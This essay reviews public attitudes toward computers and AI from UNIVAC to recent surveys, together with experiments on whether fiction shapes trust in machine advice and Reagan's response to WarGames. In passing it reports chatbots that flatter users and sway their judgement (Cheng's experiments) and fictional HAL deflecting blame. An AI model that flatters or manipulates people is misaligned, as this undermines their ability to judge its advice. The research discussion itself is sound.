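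They had ignored good advice, like the villagers in "The Old Man in the Cave", but they had a better excuse. The machine had no record of forecasting elections in public, it was working from very few votes, and a mistake on live television would have embarrassed everyone. One success also doesn't show much about a forecaster, since somebody who predicted a landslide at every election would have been right that night too.

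Jack Gould of *The New York Times* called UNIVAC "more of a nuisance than a help" at the time. But a computer that knew better than the experts made a good story, and Asimov took it to an extreme three years later in "Franchise".

Other broadcasts also tried to make computers less alarming. In December 1951, the CBS journalist Edward Murrow interviewed a Navy computer called Whirlwind, with what he called considerable trepidation. An admiral asked it about the fuel consumption and speed of a rocket, and declared the answer very good. Murrow said he had understood neither the question nor the answer. Most of his viewers presumably had not either, and had to trust the admiral's judgment.

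A Warner Brothers cartoon of the same decade, "To Hare Is Human", made a joke of relying on such a machine. Wile E. Coyote builds a UNIVAC from a kit and asks it how to catch Bugs Bunny. Every suggestion backfires, yet he keeps asking for more. When a rock is about to fall on him, he asks what to do, and the machine tells him to go back and take his medicine, so he does. Bugs has been inside it all along, writing the answers. The cartoon probably had a much larger audience than any story in *Astounding*, but people could laugh at the coyote without expecting to behave like him.

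### The electronic brain at the office

Once businesses began to buy computers in the 1950s, people came to see the giant brain as a threat to their jobs. The historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases on the subject in IBM's archives, according to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*. In one cartoon, an angry boss reminds an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that.

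In the film *Desk Set* (1957), an engineer installs a computer in the research department of a television network and promises that it will help the staff. A computer then issues dismissal notices to all of them, as well as to the head of the network and the engineer, who isn't on the payroll.

Employees had a more immediate reason than films or cartoons to worry about computers. Before buying a computer, a company would typically send methods engineers round the office to see which tasks it could automate. Employees who had just explained their most routine tasks to these engineers feared for their jobs, whatever management promised.

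The manufacturers responded with a publicity campaign and testified before Congress to persuade people that electronic brains would not destroy jobs. They could cite a 1961 government study of 20 companies, which found that installing a large computer affected 2,800 employees but only nine lost their jobs. Yood thinks the figure is a little misleading, because some firms moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

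The computer industry needed managers to believe that a computer could do a clerk's work, but it also needed clerks to believe the opposite.

### A tool and a thinking machine

The best early evidence of what Americans believed about computers comes from a survey that the researcher Robert S. Lee carried out in 1963 and reported in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. An article by Lee in the magazine *Datamation* in December 1966, almost certainly about the same survey, gives the sample as 3,000 personal interviews and sums up the finding as public unease over the computer's supposed ability to think.

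Lee found two beliefs. One was that the computer is a beneficial tool. The other was that it is an awesome thinking machine, more or less independent of the people who run it. Martin reproduces five of the statements that expressed the second belief:

- computers can think as a human being thinks;
- they make you feel that machines can be smarter than people;
- there is no limit to what they can do;
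- electronic brain machines are strange and frightening;
- they are so amazing that they stagger the imagination.

Lee found that the two beliefs were independent, so whether someone held one didn't help predict whether he held the other. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of people thought computers were useful tools and 40 per cent thought they were thinking machines. Then 28 per cent would hold both beliefs (0.7 × 0.4) and 18 per cent would hold neither (0.3 × 0.6). The public therefore didn't divide into supporters and opponents of the computer. Someone could be glad that it forecast the weather and still find it uncanny, much as Leinster's townspeople depended on their logics and came to fear them.

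Of the attitudes in the early surveys, the belief in a thinking machine is closest to the fiction, but the five statements measure it only roughly. Agreeing with any of them counts as believing, and some people will agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out. An engineer who knew exactly how a computer worked could honestly agree that it staggered his imagination. None of the statements is about advice, and a person may think a machine is cleverer than he is without wanting its guidance on personal matters.

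*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) brought the same idea to *Fortune*'s business readers the year after Lee's interviews. According to Martin, surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 still found a significant number of people who saw computers as awesome thinking machines. She doesn't give the percentages, so it isn't clear whether the belief was fading.

The 1981 survey was Australian, and P. R. Morrison published it in 1983 as *A survey of attitudes toward computers*. The Australians were worried that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people and control their lives. Morrison suggests that attitudes might have changed since Lee's study, but Australians could also have been more worried than Americans all along. Comparing Americans in 1963 with Australians in 1981 can't separate the two explanations.

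### Do computers make mistakes?

One survey comes closer to showing whether people would trust a computer's answer. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reported the replies of 843 people in the United States and Germany, collected between February and July 1975 for the magazine *Creative Computing*. They rated 17 statements on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Some of the results the magazine printed are below, with the two levels of agreement combined, the two levels of disagreement combined, and neutral answers omitted.

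| Statement | Adults: agree | Adults: disagree | Young people: agree | Young people: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person today cannot escape the influence of computers | 91.6% | 4.0% | 66.6% | 17.7% |
| Computers will improve health care | 78.5% | 5.3% | 54.1% | 11.9% |
| Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe | 72.6% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 23.4% |
| Computer polls and predictions influence the outcome of elections | 48.1% | 27.5% | 44.2% | 26.9% |
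| Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number | 37.4% | 50.3% | 39.9% | 30.5% |
| Computers are beyond the understanding of the typical person | 25.2% | 61.6% | 30.6% | 49.2% |
| Computers make mistakes at least 10% of the time | 9.6% | 76.7% | 10.3% | 60.0% |
| Programmers and operators make mistakes, but computers are mostly error free | 67.0% | 19.3% | 72.3% | 13.3% |

The sample was not representative, because about a third of the respondents had training or experience in using computers, a much higher share than was normal in 1975. Ahl writes that 36 per cent were students or people of 20 and under, but the table has 543 young people and 300 adults, which would make the young group 64 per cent. He may have swapped the two groups when he wrote the article.

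The last two statements matter most for advice. Ahl treated them as a test of knowledge and counted it as correct to say that people make the mistakes and computers rarely do. About two-thirds of the respondents gave that answer. It was right about the hardware, but someone who takes advice from a computer also depends on the program and the data, so a programmer's mistake can still give them a wrong diagnosis.

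HAL makes the same distinction in *2001* when he blames human error. Most of Ahl's respondents had better reason than Poe to think that machines hardly ever make mistakes, but that belief was still a poor guide to whether they should follow a computer's advice.

Nearly half of respondents agreed that computer predictions influence the outcome of elections, which alarmed Ahl. In Creative Computing he took this to mean that almost half the public felt such predictions affected their own votes, but respondents hadn't said that, and many may have been thinking of other people.

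He also compared his results with a national survey that *Time* and a federation of computing societies had sponsored in 1971. The share of adults who thought computers dehumanised society had fallen from 54 per cent to 37 per cent by 1975, though the number of computer users in his sample could explain much of the drop. But support for computerised credit records had also fallen, with 64 per cent thinking them worthwhile, compared with 75 per cent in 1971.

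Privacy remained a common worry. *US weighs computers*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in January 1980, reported a Louis Harris poll in which 60 per cent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life. Slightly more than half thought computers threatened privacy, and 80 per cent thought they made it easier to get confidential information improperly.

*Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) reports a 1984 telephone survey of 1,076 Texans. Fifty-two per cent thought the new technology, which included interactive cable television as well as computers, would let the government invade people's privacy, but 58 per cent thought it would give them more control over what they watched and read.

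The public seems to have worried more about the files computers kept than about the instructions they gave. In Leinster's 1946 story, the logics expose a whole town's secrets, but most other stories about advice machines have different subjects. In "All the Troubles of the World", the trouble comes from Multivac's instructions, not its files.

### Distrust and use

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom how they felt about eight common visions of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, in which AI makes life easier or longer, caused more excitement than concern. About a quarter of respondents explained AI as robots. The survey is good evidence that familiar stories about AI made people anxious, but the researchers supplied the stories, and respondents might not have thought of them unprompted. The survey also predates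 ChatGPT, so most respondents had never used a capable chatbot.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published since 2011, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. People tend to support AI when they think it helps human judgement, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical when they think it replaces judgement or threatens their rights, as in surveillance. Asking people only whether they trust AI therefore can't reveal much about their views.

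People's answers to such questions still differ sharply from what they do. The University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sixty-six per cent used AI regularly and 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

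Americans had similar reservations in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About three-quarters thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, unlike Forster's characters, who pray to the Book of the Machine.

Records of use give a different impression. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, classified a large sample of messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). About half asked for information or advice. Roughly 6 per cent concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and about 2 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in the middle of 2025, so the health and self-care group alone would amount to about 150 million a day.

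People who distrust AI and use it anyway aren't necessarily being inconsistent. Asking takes almost no effort, and someone can use a chatbot's soup recipe but ignore its views on his lawsuit, or check what it tells him. More worryingly, people's stated distrust may not protect them, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on flattering chatbots. A poll would have recorded the participants' lower opinion of AI replies but not how far those replies swayed them.

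### Catchphrases and blessings

Phrases from fiction have entered ordinary speech, but using them doesn't show that people believe the stories. "Does not compute" was a catchphrase of the android in the American comedy *My Living Doll* in 1964, and the robot in *Lost in Space* made it better known from 1965. Fictional machines typically say it when faced with a contradiction or an emotion, and in some series a contradiction makes them blow up. Later comedies such as *The Simpsons* and *Futurama* mock the idea, which their writers could expect viewers to recognise. Viewers who laugh at an exploding robot probably know that a contradiction doesn't make a real computer explode.

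"Computer says no" comes from the British sketch show *Little Britain*, in which a bored clerk types in a customer's reasonable request and reports the result. Many people have dealt with an office where nobody would overrule the screen, and they may quote the sketch because it describes something they already knew. The joke is also more about the clerk, who uses the computer to avoid a small amount of work, than about the computer. Norbert Wiener thought officials would use machines to avoid responsibility for terrible decisions.

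In *"Blessed by the algorithm"* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler examines how people use that phrase on social media. They say it when a platform has shown them something they like, brought their posts a large audience or offered them a good job. One person used it about an empty row of seats on a long flight. Singler connects the phrase with a wider habit of talking about AI in religious terms, as if it were a god that hands out favours for reasons of its own.

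The comparison has some basis, because users can't see why a platform promotes one post and buries another, just as the Lydians couldn't see how Delphi reached its answers. But talk of being blessed by an algorithm may be only a figure of speech, as when people thank the weather gods for a dry weekend. To find out whether those who feel blessed by an algorithm trust it more than others do, researchers would have to ask them or observe whether they follow its recommendations.

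### News, advertising and experience

Even where the public's beliefs resemble the stories, people could have picked them up elsewhere, most obviously from the news. Headlines in 1946 described ENIAC as intelligent and infallible, 17 years before Lee's interviews. Advertising is another possible source. Martin cites William Aspray and Donald Beaver, who studied 30 years of computer advertisements and concluded that their images and metaphors had considerably affected how people understood computers and what they thought computers were for.

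Film and television used much the same images. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, an essay on screen computers from the 1950s to the 1970s, discusses *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), a comedy in which sailors use a naval computer to predict roulette results. The computer's inventor talks about its grey matter and electronic nerves. When asked whether it can think, he says no, but adds that it has a superhuman memory. Viewers could have concluded from the film either that computers think or that they don't.

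Experience with computers is the hardest source of people's views to separate from the others. *The computer and you* (Spinrad, 1965) described a survey of people who used computers at work. Some feared, as Forster did, that thinking would suffer, but they may well have got this fear from watching their colleagues. The heaviest users were the most convinced that they would come to use computers more. One commentator replied that people who think sloppily with a computer would also think sloppily without one.

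Experience with computers also seems to make them less mysterious. In Ahl's survey, 49 per cent of the young people disagreed that computers were beyond the understanding of a typical person. At schools that taught with computers, more than 80 per cent of students thought they could understand computers themselves. The questions differ slightly, and schools that could afford a computer in 1975 probably had other advantages, but the gap is large.

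In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) report on a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. They list experience with tools like ChatGPT among the main factors associated with how much people worry about AI. Using these tools may reduce worry, or people who worry less may try them sooner, and a survey taken at one time can't be used to determine which.

These sources also borrowed from one another. In February 1946 the *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC a mathematical Frankenstein, so even people who didn't read novels could encounter an image from fiction in the news. *Desk Set* took its plot from offices, and "Franchise" took its premise from a news broadcast. A man who told one of Lee's interviewers in 1963 that machines could be smarter than people might have been thinking of a story by Asimov, an advertisement, election night on CBS, or the new machine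 in the payroll department.

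## Does fiction change how far people trust advice from a machine?

Nobody has yet shown that fiction changes how far people trust advice from a machine. Several studies have compared people who had encountered a story with similar people who hadn't, but those described here measured feelings about robots, opinions on AI or stated intentions rather than whether people followed a machine's advice.

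*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research published in English up to 2025, covers some of the best-known studies. Pintér found few experiments and no studies that followed the same people over a long period. The results are mixed, and Pintér concludes that the effect of science fiction on the public depends heavily on context.

### Two ways a story could work

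Cultivation theory, which dates from 1970s research on television, holds that long exposure to recurring portrayals changes what people think the real world is like. Someone who has watched fictional computers betray people for twenty years may come to expect the same of real ones, without having any particular film in mind. If the theory is right, heavy viewers of science fiction should have expectations closer to the genre's usual portrayals than light viewers do, and one more film should make little difference to either group.

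Narrative transportation means absorption in a story. A reader picturing the scene and worrying about the characters has less attention left to question what the story implies. On this account, a single story can change a belief, and the effect should be strongest in the most absorbed readers. The two routes can also work together, since people absorbed by science fiction will probably seek out more of it.

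Neither theory predicts whether fiction will raise or lower trust in advice, because that depends on what the fiction shows. Leinster's logics are never wrong, yet they nearly wreck a town. A reader influenced by the story might become more willing to believe a machine's facts but more afraid of its plans. If a researcher then asked how far he trusted AI, the two changes could cancel out, and the story would seem to have had no effect.

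Science fiction may also persuade less than other fiction. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments by Rapp and colleagues in which people used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from stories with ordinary settings.

### How researchers measure trust in advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and gives a final answer. The weight is the distance he moved divided by the distance he could have moved:

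weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose you guess that a jar holds 200 sweets, a machine estimates 300, and you settle on 240. You moved 40 of a possible 100, so the weight you gave its advice is 0.4. The weight is 0 if you ignore the advice and 1 if you adopt it.

Researchers test whether it matters that the adviser is a machine by giving two groups the same advice, telling one group that it came from a computer and the other that it came from a person. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people give the computer's advice less weight, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more. Neither is necessarily a mistake, because a machine may be better or worse at the task than a person.

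The average weight people give to advice can also hide how well they use it. Someone who moves halfway towards every recommendation has an average of 0.5, but so does someone who adopts all the good recommendations and rejects all the bad ones, if there are equal numbers of each. To detect overreliance, researchers therefore need to include advice they know to be wrong.

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports experiments with more than 1,100 online workers on tasks involving images, text and tables of data. Whether participants already believed that the source suited the task was a key factor in how receptive they were to its advice. If fiction affects how people take advice, it could plausibly do so by supplying some of those beliefs.

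Most studies of fiction use a questionnaire instead, which is cheaper. This method misses more when what people say about an adviser doesn't match what they do. The two matched fairly well in an experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018). Participants who learned after each decision whether they had been right gave their highest trust ratings to an adviser whose bias ran against their own and their lowest to one who shared it. Each adviser's measured influence on them followed a similar pattern.

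Trust and following advice were less closely linked in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people checking facts with an AI system's help. The correlation between their trust in the system and their tendency to follow its recommendations was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the differences in following. In their experiments on flattery, Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between people's opinion of an AI system and its influence on them.

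Trust and reliance on advice are only loosely correlated, so any effect of fiction on trust would have a smaller effect on reliance. Suppose a film lowered people's trust by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, and affected their behaviour only through trust. Even if the correlation of 0.425 were entirely causal, their reliance on advice would fall by only 0.085 standard deviations, which few experiments are large enough to detect.

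Lower trust might help people use a machine better. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A story that left readers equally suspicious could lead them to check a machine's advice carefully rather than refuse it.

### Experiments with films and stories

Appel and colleagues tested the effect of a whole film. They recruited 65 young adults from social science classes and excluded those who missed the follow-up or already knew one of the films, leaving 56. Of these, 29 had been randomly assigned to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length and popularity in which journalists interview the inventor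 of a time machine. Everyone answered questions about elder-care robots straight after the film and again online about 16 days later.

The robot film gave people a much clearer idea of what such robots are for. On a five-point scale, they scored 1.00 point higher than the others at first and 0.97 higher at the follow-up. But they were hardly more willing to use one, scoring only 0.16 of a point higher at first and 0.12 later, and either difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error around the 0.16 runs from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds, so the experiment can't rule out a meaningful effect in either direction. With groups this small, the true difference would have had to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

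Appel and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect effect. The film raised clarity by 1.00. Each extra point of clarity went with a 0.38-point higher rating of how well such robots fitted the person's principles and life, and each point on that rating went with 0.79 more willingness to use them. The product of the three, 0.30, is statistically significant. But the study randomized only which film people saw. The other two links are correlations, and people who already liked the idea of a robot carer may have felt they understood it better.

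Other indirect routes also seem to have reduced the total effect. The total was 0.16 and the direct effect was 0.03, so if one indirect route contributed 0.30, the others together must have contributed about −0.17. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot may put some people off.

The experiment also tested the effect of transportation. Viewers were about equally absorbed in the two films, with averages of 5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale. People who were more absorbed in the robot film should have changed more. The researchers found no sign of this, but with a sample of 56 they could have detected only a strong pattern.

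In an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. This is better evidence for the effect of stories, because both groups learned about the robot but only one did so through a story. However, people may find a robot less eerie without being more willing to take its advice.

According to Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter wanted to know whether science fiction influences the debate over autonomous weapons, which campaigners for a ban call "killer robots". Pintér describes their survey experiment, which the polling company YouGov ran in 2013 with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Changing how the questions presented the weapons, or reminding people of science fiction beforehand, had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter has also reported that calling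 the campaign "Stop Killer Robots" did not change how many people supported it. She thinks people fear these weapons because the weapons themselves are frightening, whatever they are called.

Young and Carpenter found that people who consumed more science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Viewers of gloomy series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose them than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. The researchers didn't assign people to watch either, so people who already disliked weapons may have chosen different series for reasons unrelated to robots. The effect of reminding people of science fiction is more interesting, because the researchers controlled who was reminded. The reminder seems to have increased opposition mainly among people who had consumed a lot of science fiction, as one would expect if the stories had influenced them.

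Fiction can also change one attitude without changing trust. *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories that were not about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The researchers found no evidence that the stories lowered trust in politics, although many people had assumed they would.

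### Texts that are not fiction

*The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reading a few paragraphs of plain information changes how much people trust AI. If it does, it would be easier to believe that a novel could too. In the study, 280 Italian adults read about the history of AI, its technical abilities, or how to make tiramisu. They then imagined using AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships, and rated how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to comply with it.

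Neither text about AI had a significant effect. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to comply was 4.25 after the history, 4.51 after the technical text and 4.30 after the recipe. The AI's purpose mattered much more. People trusted it most in insurance, less in medicine and least in relationships. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they also generally preferred systems that recommend something to systems that generate something.

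Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, found a similar reluctance about relationships. In the spring of 2024, 1,491 American adults read short news extracts on language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific advances in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. Because everyone read about some advance, and the two groups read about different ones, the results compare trust in AI with trust in other science. They don't show that reading about AI lowered anyone's trust.

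Chen's Nayana and Liu's Sai both get into trouble by letting a machine interfere in their love lives, so the two surveys' results match the fiction on this point. But people could easily reach the same view without reading either story, since most would also object to romantic advice from an insurance company's staff.

Two other experiments had clearer effects. Guidi and colleagues describe a study in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave people different beliefs about an AI's inner motives, which significantly changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people thought it was. According to Pintér, James Bingaman and colleagues used text and pictures, some from films, to present AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box, and this affected people's support for developing or banning it.

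It may matter that Pataranutaporn's participants learned something about the motives of a particular AI, while Guidi's read about AI in general. A story like "Liar!" is also about one machine's motives. If this difference matters, fiction would affect trust most when an adviser reminds people of a character they know, as a calm-voiced computer might remind them of HAL. The two studies differ in too many other ways to test this. Bingaman's participants saw a film still beside a paragraph of argument, which is a poor substitute for watching the film, so we can learn little about cinema from that result.

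How valid people find a prediction about themselves can depend more on whether it is favourable than on whether it comes from an AI or from astrology. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people filled in invented tests, played an investment game, and then read invented predictions about how they would behave as investors. The predictions supposedly came from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. A reference group that received favourable predictions rated the AI's validity at 5.10 out of 7, about the same as that of personality psychology and 0.66 points higher than that of astrology. Unfavourable predictions, which the researchers assigned at random, lowered perceived validity by 1.19 points.

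People who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, and to believe in the paranormal generally. Those who did better on tests of reflective thinking were no less convinced. Lee and colleagues didn't ask what fiction their participants read or watched, and nobody had to invest money based on a prediction. But the study suggests that a general readiness to believe in prophecy could easily be mistaken for an effect of science fiction, if people with that readiness also enjoy the genre.

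### What science fiction fans believe

Surveys suit cultivation theory better than experiments with a single film because they can cover years of exposure. But they can't separate the effect of the fiction from the traits of the people who choose it.

The surveys disagree about the direction of the relationship. Pintér describes one by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, who questioned a representative sample of 1,541 Americans in 2015. About 26 per cent reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as age and education.

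A later representative US survey by Paul Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether people supported AI. Fans who followed technology news supported it more, while fans who often talked about technology supported it less. When explaining how they understood AI, 11 per cent of respondents mentioned science fiction, such as *Terminator*, HAL and *Star Trek*.

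An online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 tested cultivation and transportation together, though on two technologies that don't yet exist: uploading human minds to computers and terraforming, which means making other planets fit to live on. Each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing went with 0.31 of a point more support for mind uploading, on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.16 more for terraforming. Absorption appeared to account for nearly all of the link between viewing and support for terraforming, but almost none of the link for mind uploading. Following science and technology news was a stronger predictor than viewing, at just over 0.4 of a point per step for each technology.

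Films about uploaded minds are often horrifying, so a simple version of cultivation theory would predict that viewers would oppose the technology. But even a frightening film may make a technology seem exciting, or people who find technology exciting may watch more science fiction. The measure of absorption is also flawed, because people who seldom watched science fiction automatically scored zero, so it partly repeats the measure of viewing.

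### Imagining a future and expecting it

Interviews can show how people use the stories, though they can't measure an effect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Thirty took part in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and a different thirty in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they thought would happen.

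Fifty of the 60 participants mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This is a problem for any survey that counts hours of viewing, because people who never watch the films learn the plots from jokes and conversation. The light viewers used as a comparison group therefore know the stories too.

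Students found bad futures easy to describe, and could do it just by naming *The Matrix*. Their good futures were vaguer and more modest, such as better healthcare or a house that cleaned itself. Most didn't expect the bad futures to happen. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic, while the rest typically thought the films exaggerated something true. They tended to put anything resembling the films a hundred or two hundred years away. A few thought better of AI because the films seemed so unfair to it.

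This gap between what people imagine and what they expect helps to explain the weak results elsewhere. A film can give someone a vivid picture of a machine dictatorship without changing what he thinks will happen next year, let alone whether he asks a chatbot about his headache. The students' nightmares were also mostly about uprisings, dictatorship, uselessness and loneliness, which have little to do with advice. Even a strong fear of a *Terminator*-style uprising would give no particular reason to doubt a recommendation.

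According to Pintér, Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger had earlier reached a similar view from 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. People often mentioned science fiction, but ironically or as a quick way to make a point, and seldom as a source of facts. However, people may not notice how a story has affected them, and they may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they get their opinions from films.

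Experience with AI may also displace expectations that come from fiction. The students in the second group relied less on science fiction and more on their own use of tools like ChatGPT, and they worried more about misinformation and jobs. In an Austrian-led study that Pintér summarises, people arrived with expectations and fears from films and adjusted them once they met an actual robot. If this pattern is general, fiction should matter most for advisers that people haven't tried yet. However, Vicsek and Pinter's two groups contained different people, so the difference between them doesn't show that any individual's views changed.

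### Could infallible computers make people less forgiving?

Psychologists call the belief that machines rarely make mistakes the "perfect automation schema". People who hold it trust a machine readily at first, but lose trust sharply after one visible error. This is more reasonable than it sounds, as a made-up example shows. Suppose you think a new adviser has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, and that a faulty adviser is wrong half the time.

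| Adviser | How often you expect a sound one to be wrong | Chance that it is faulty, after one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 time in 10 | 21% |
| A machine | 1 time in 1,000 | 96% |

The reasoning is the same in both rows. People expect a person to make mistakes, but when a machine that should almost never make one does, it suggests that the machine is broken. Anyone who starts with too high an opinion of machines will therefore trust them too much until the first mistake, and may then stop using an adviser that is still better than they are.

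Many fictional computers could teach people to expect perfection from machines. Leinster's repairman assumes that a logic can't be wrong, Calvin and Byerley assume the same about the Machines, and HAL says it of himself. The astronauts in *2001* behave as the schema predicts when they plan to disconnect HAL over a single mistake. Long exposure to such stories could plausibly strengthen the schema, but none of the studies described here tests this.

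There are also reasons to doubt that fiction leads people to expect machines to be infallible. People had other grounds for that belief, from Poe's argument about the chess player to the headlines about ENIAC, and computers are extremely reliable at arithmetic. Many fictional computers malfunction, so heavy viewers would see plenty of errors too. And anyone who has watched a chatbot invent a telephone number now has better evidence about machines than HAL's claim to be incapable of error. If regular chatbot users still expect infallibility at all, they may expect it only from machines that seem to be calculating rather than conversing.

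### An experiment that would test it

A better experiment would keep Appel's random assignment and two-week delay, but replace the questionnaire about intentions with real decisions. Researchers could divide about 1,600 adults into four groups. One group would read stories about a machine adviser that is never wrong, and another would read the same stories with a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. A third would read them with a human adviser who is never wrong, and the fourth would read stories with no adviser. Each group would need several stories, because otherwise the result might depend on one memorable character.

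Two weeks later, the same people would be invited to what looked like a separate study. They would estimate 40 numbers, such as the population of a city, and be paid for accuracy. After each first estimate, they would see advice and could change their answer. The advice would be labelled as coming from an AI for half the questions and from a human expert for the other half, and would be equally good from both. A quarter of the advice would be badly wrong. After the tenth question with each adviser, the researchers would reveal one glaring mistake by that adviser.

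This would give a separate weight of advice for machines and people, for good and bad recommendations, and for the periods before and after the mistake. Comparing the readers of the infallible machine with the readers of unrelated stories would then distinguish several possibilities:

| What the stories do | Weight given to the AI before the mistake | Weight given to the AI after it |
|---|---|---|
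| Strengthen the perfect automation schema | Higher | Falls more steeply |
| Make people distrust machines | Lower | Remains lower |
| Make people check advice | Lower for bad advice only | Still lower for bad advice only |
| Nothing | The same | The same |

If the group with the infallible human adviser also gave more weight to advice from the AI, the stories would have increased their trust in advisers in general, rather than in machines specifically. About 400 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. Detecting the difference of 0.085 standard deviations in the earlier illustration would take more than 2,000 people in each group.

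Even a large experiment of this kind would test the effect of only a few stories, and cultivation is supposed to take years. To test cultivation, researchers would have to follow a panel of people, record what they watched and read, and repeat the advice task every year to see whether changes in viewing came before changes in the weight they gave to advice. They could strengthen the comparison by paying a random half of the panel to watch a long series about a machine adviser.

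Anyone already planning a film experiment could make a start with much less effort by adding a dozen estimation questions, with advice from a machine, to the follow-up questionnaire. These would take about ten minutes.

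## Has fiction influenced the people who build and govern AI?

Some of the people who build and govern AI say that fiction has influenced them, though the influence is usually smaller than later retellings suggest. It can reach people who have never seen the fiction themselves, through a product designed by someone who watched *Star Trek* or rules signed by a president who had just watched a thriller. The evidence varies widely in quality. In some cases a participant describes the influence, in others a decision merely came soon after a film, and in a few, later writers have supplied most of the connection.

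### Reagan and *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer by telephone, mistakes it for a games company's, and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The Air Force has put the computer in charge of launching missiles because too many officers refused to fire during a drill. President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, whose parents used to have the Reagans to dinner, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he arranged the screening with Nancy Reagan's office.

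The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct how President Reagan responded to the film. Four days after seeing it, at a meeting about arms talks, Reagan described the plot in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of protecting government computers and gave it a role in protecting private ones.

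This testimony is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question, but weaker evidence that the question produced the directive, because some officials had been worried about the problem for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967, sixteen years before Reagan saw the film, that a skilled intruder could roam freely through a shared network. Ware had also advised the writers of *WarGames*. When they doubted that the military would leave such a computer open to outside telephone lines, he told them that some officers did so to work from home at weekends.

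The surviving documents suggest a less dramatic history. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains an early draft of the directive and a covering note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the NSA had prepared the draft. Neither document mentions the film, but the note describes the inclusion of computers as a significant change to the scope of the old directive. Reagan's question could explain that change, since the group first met less than twelve weeks after he asked it.

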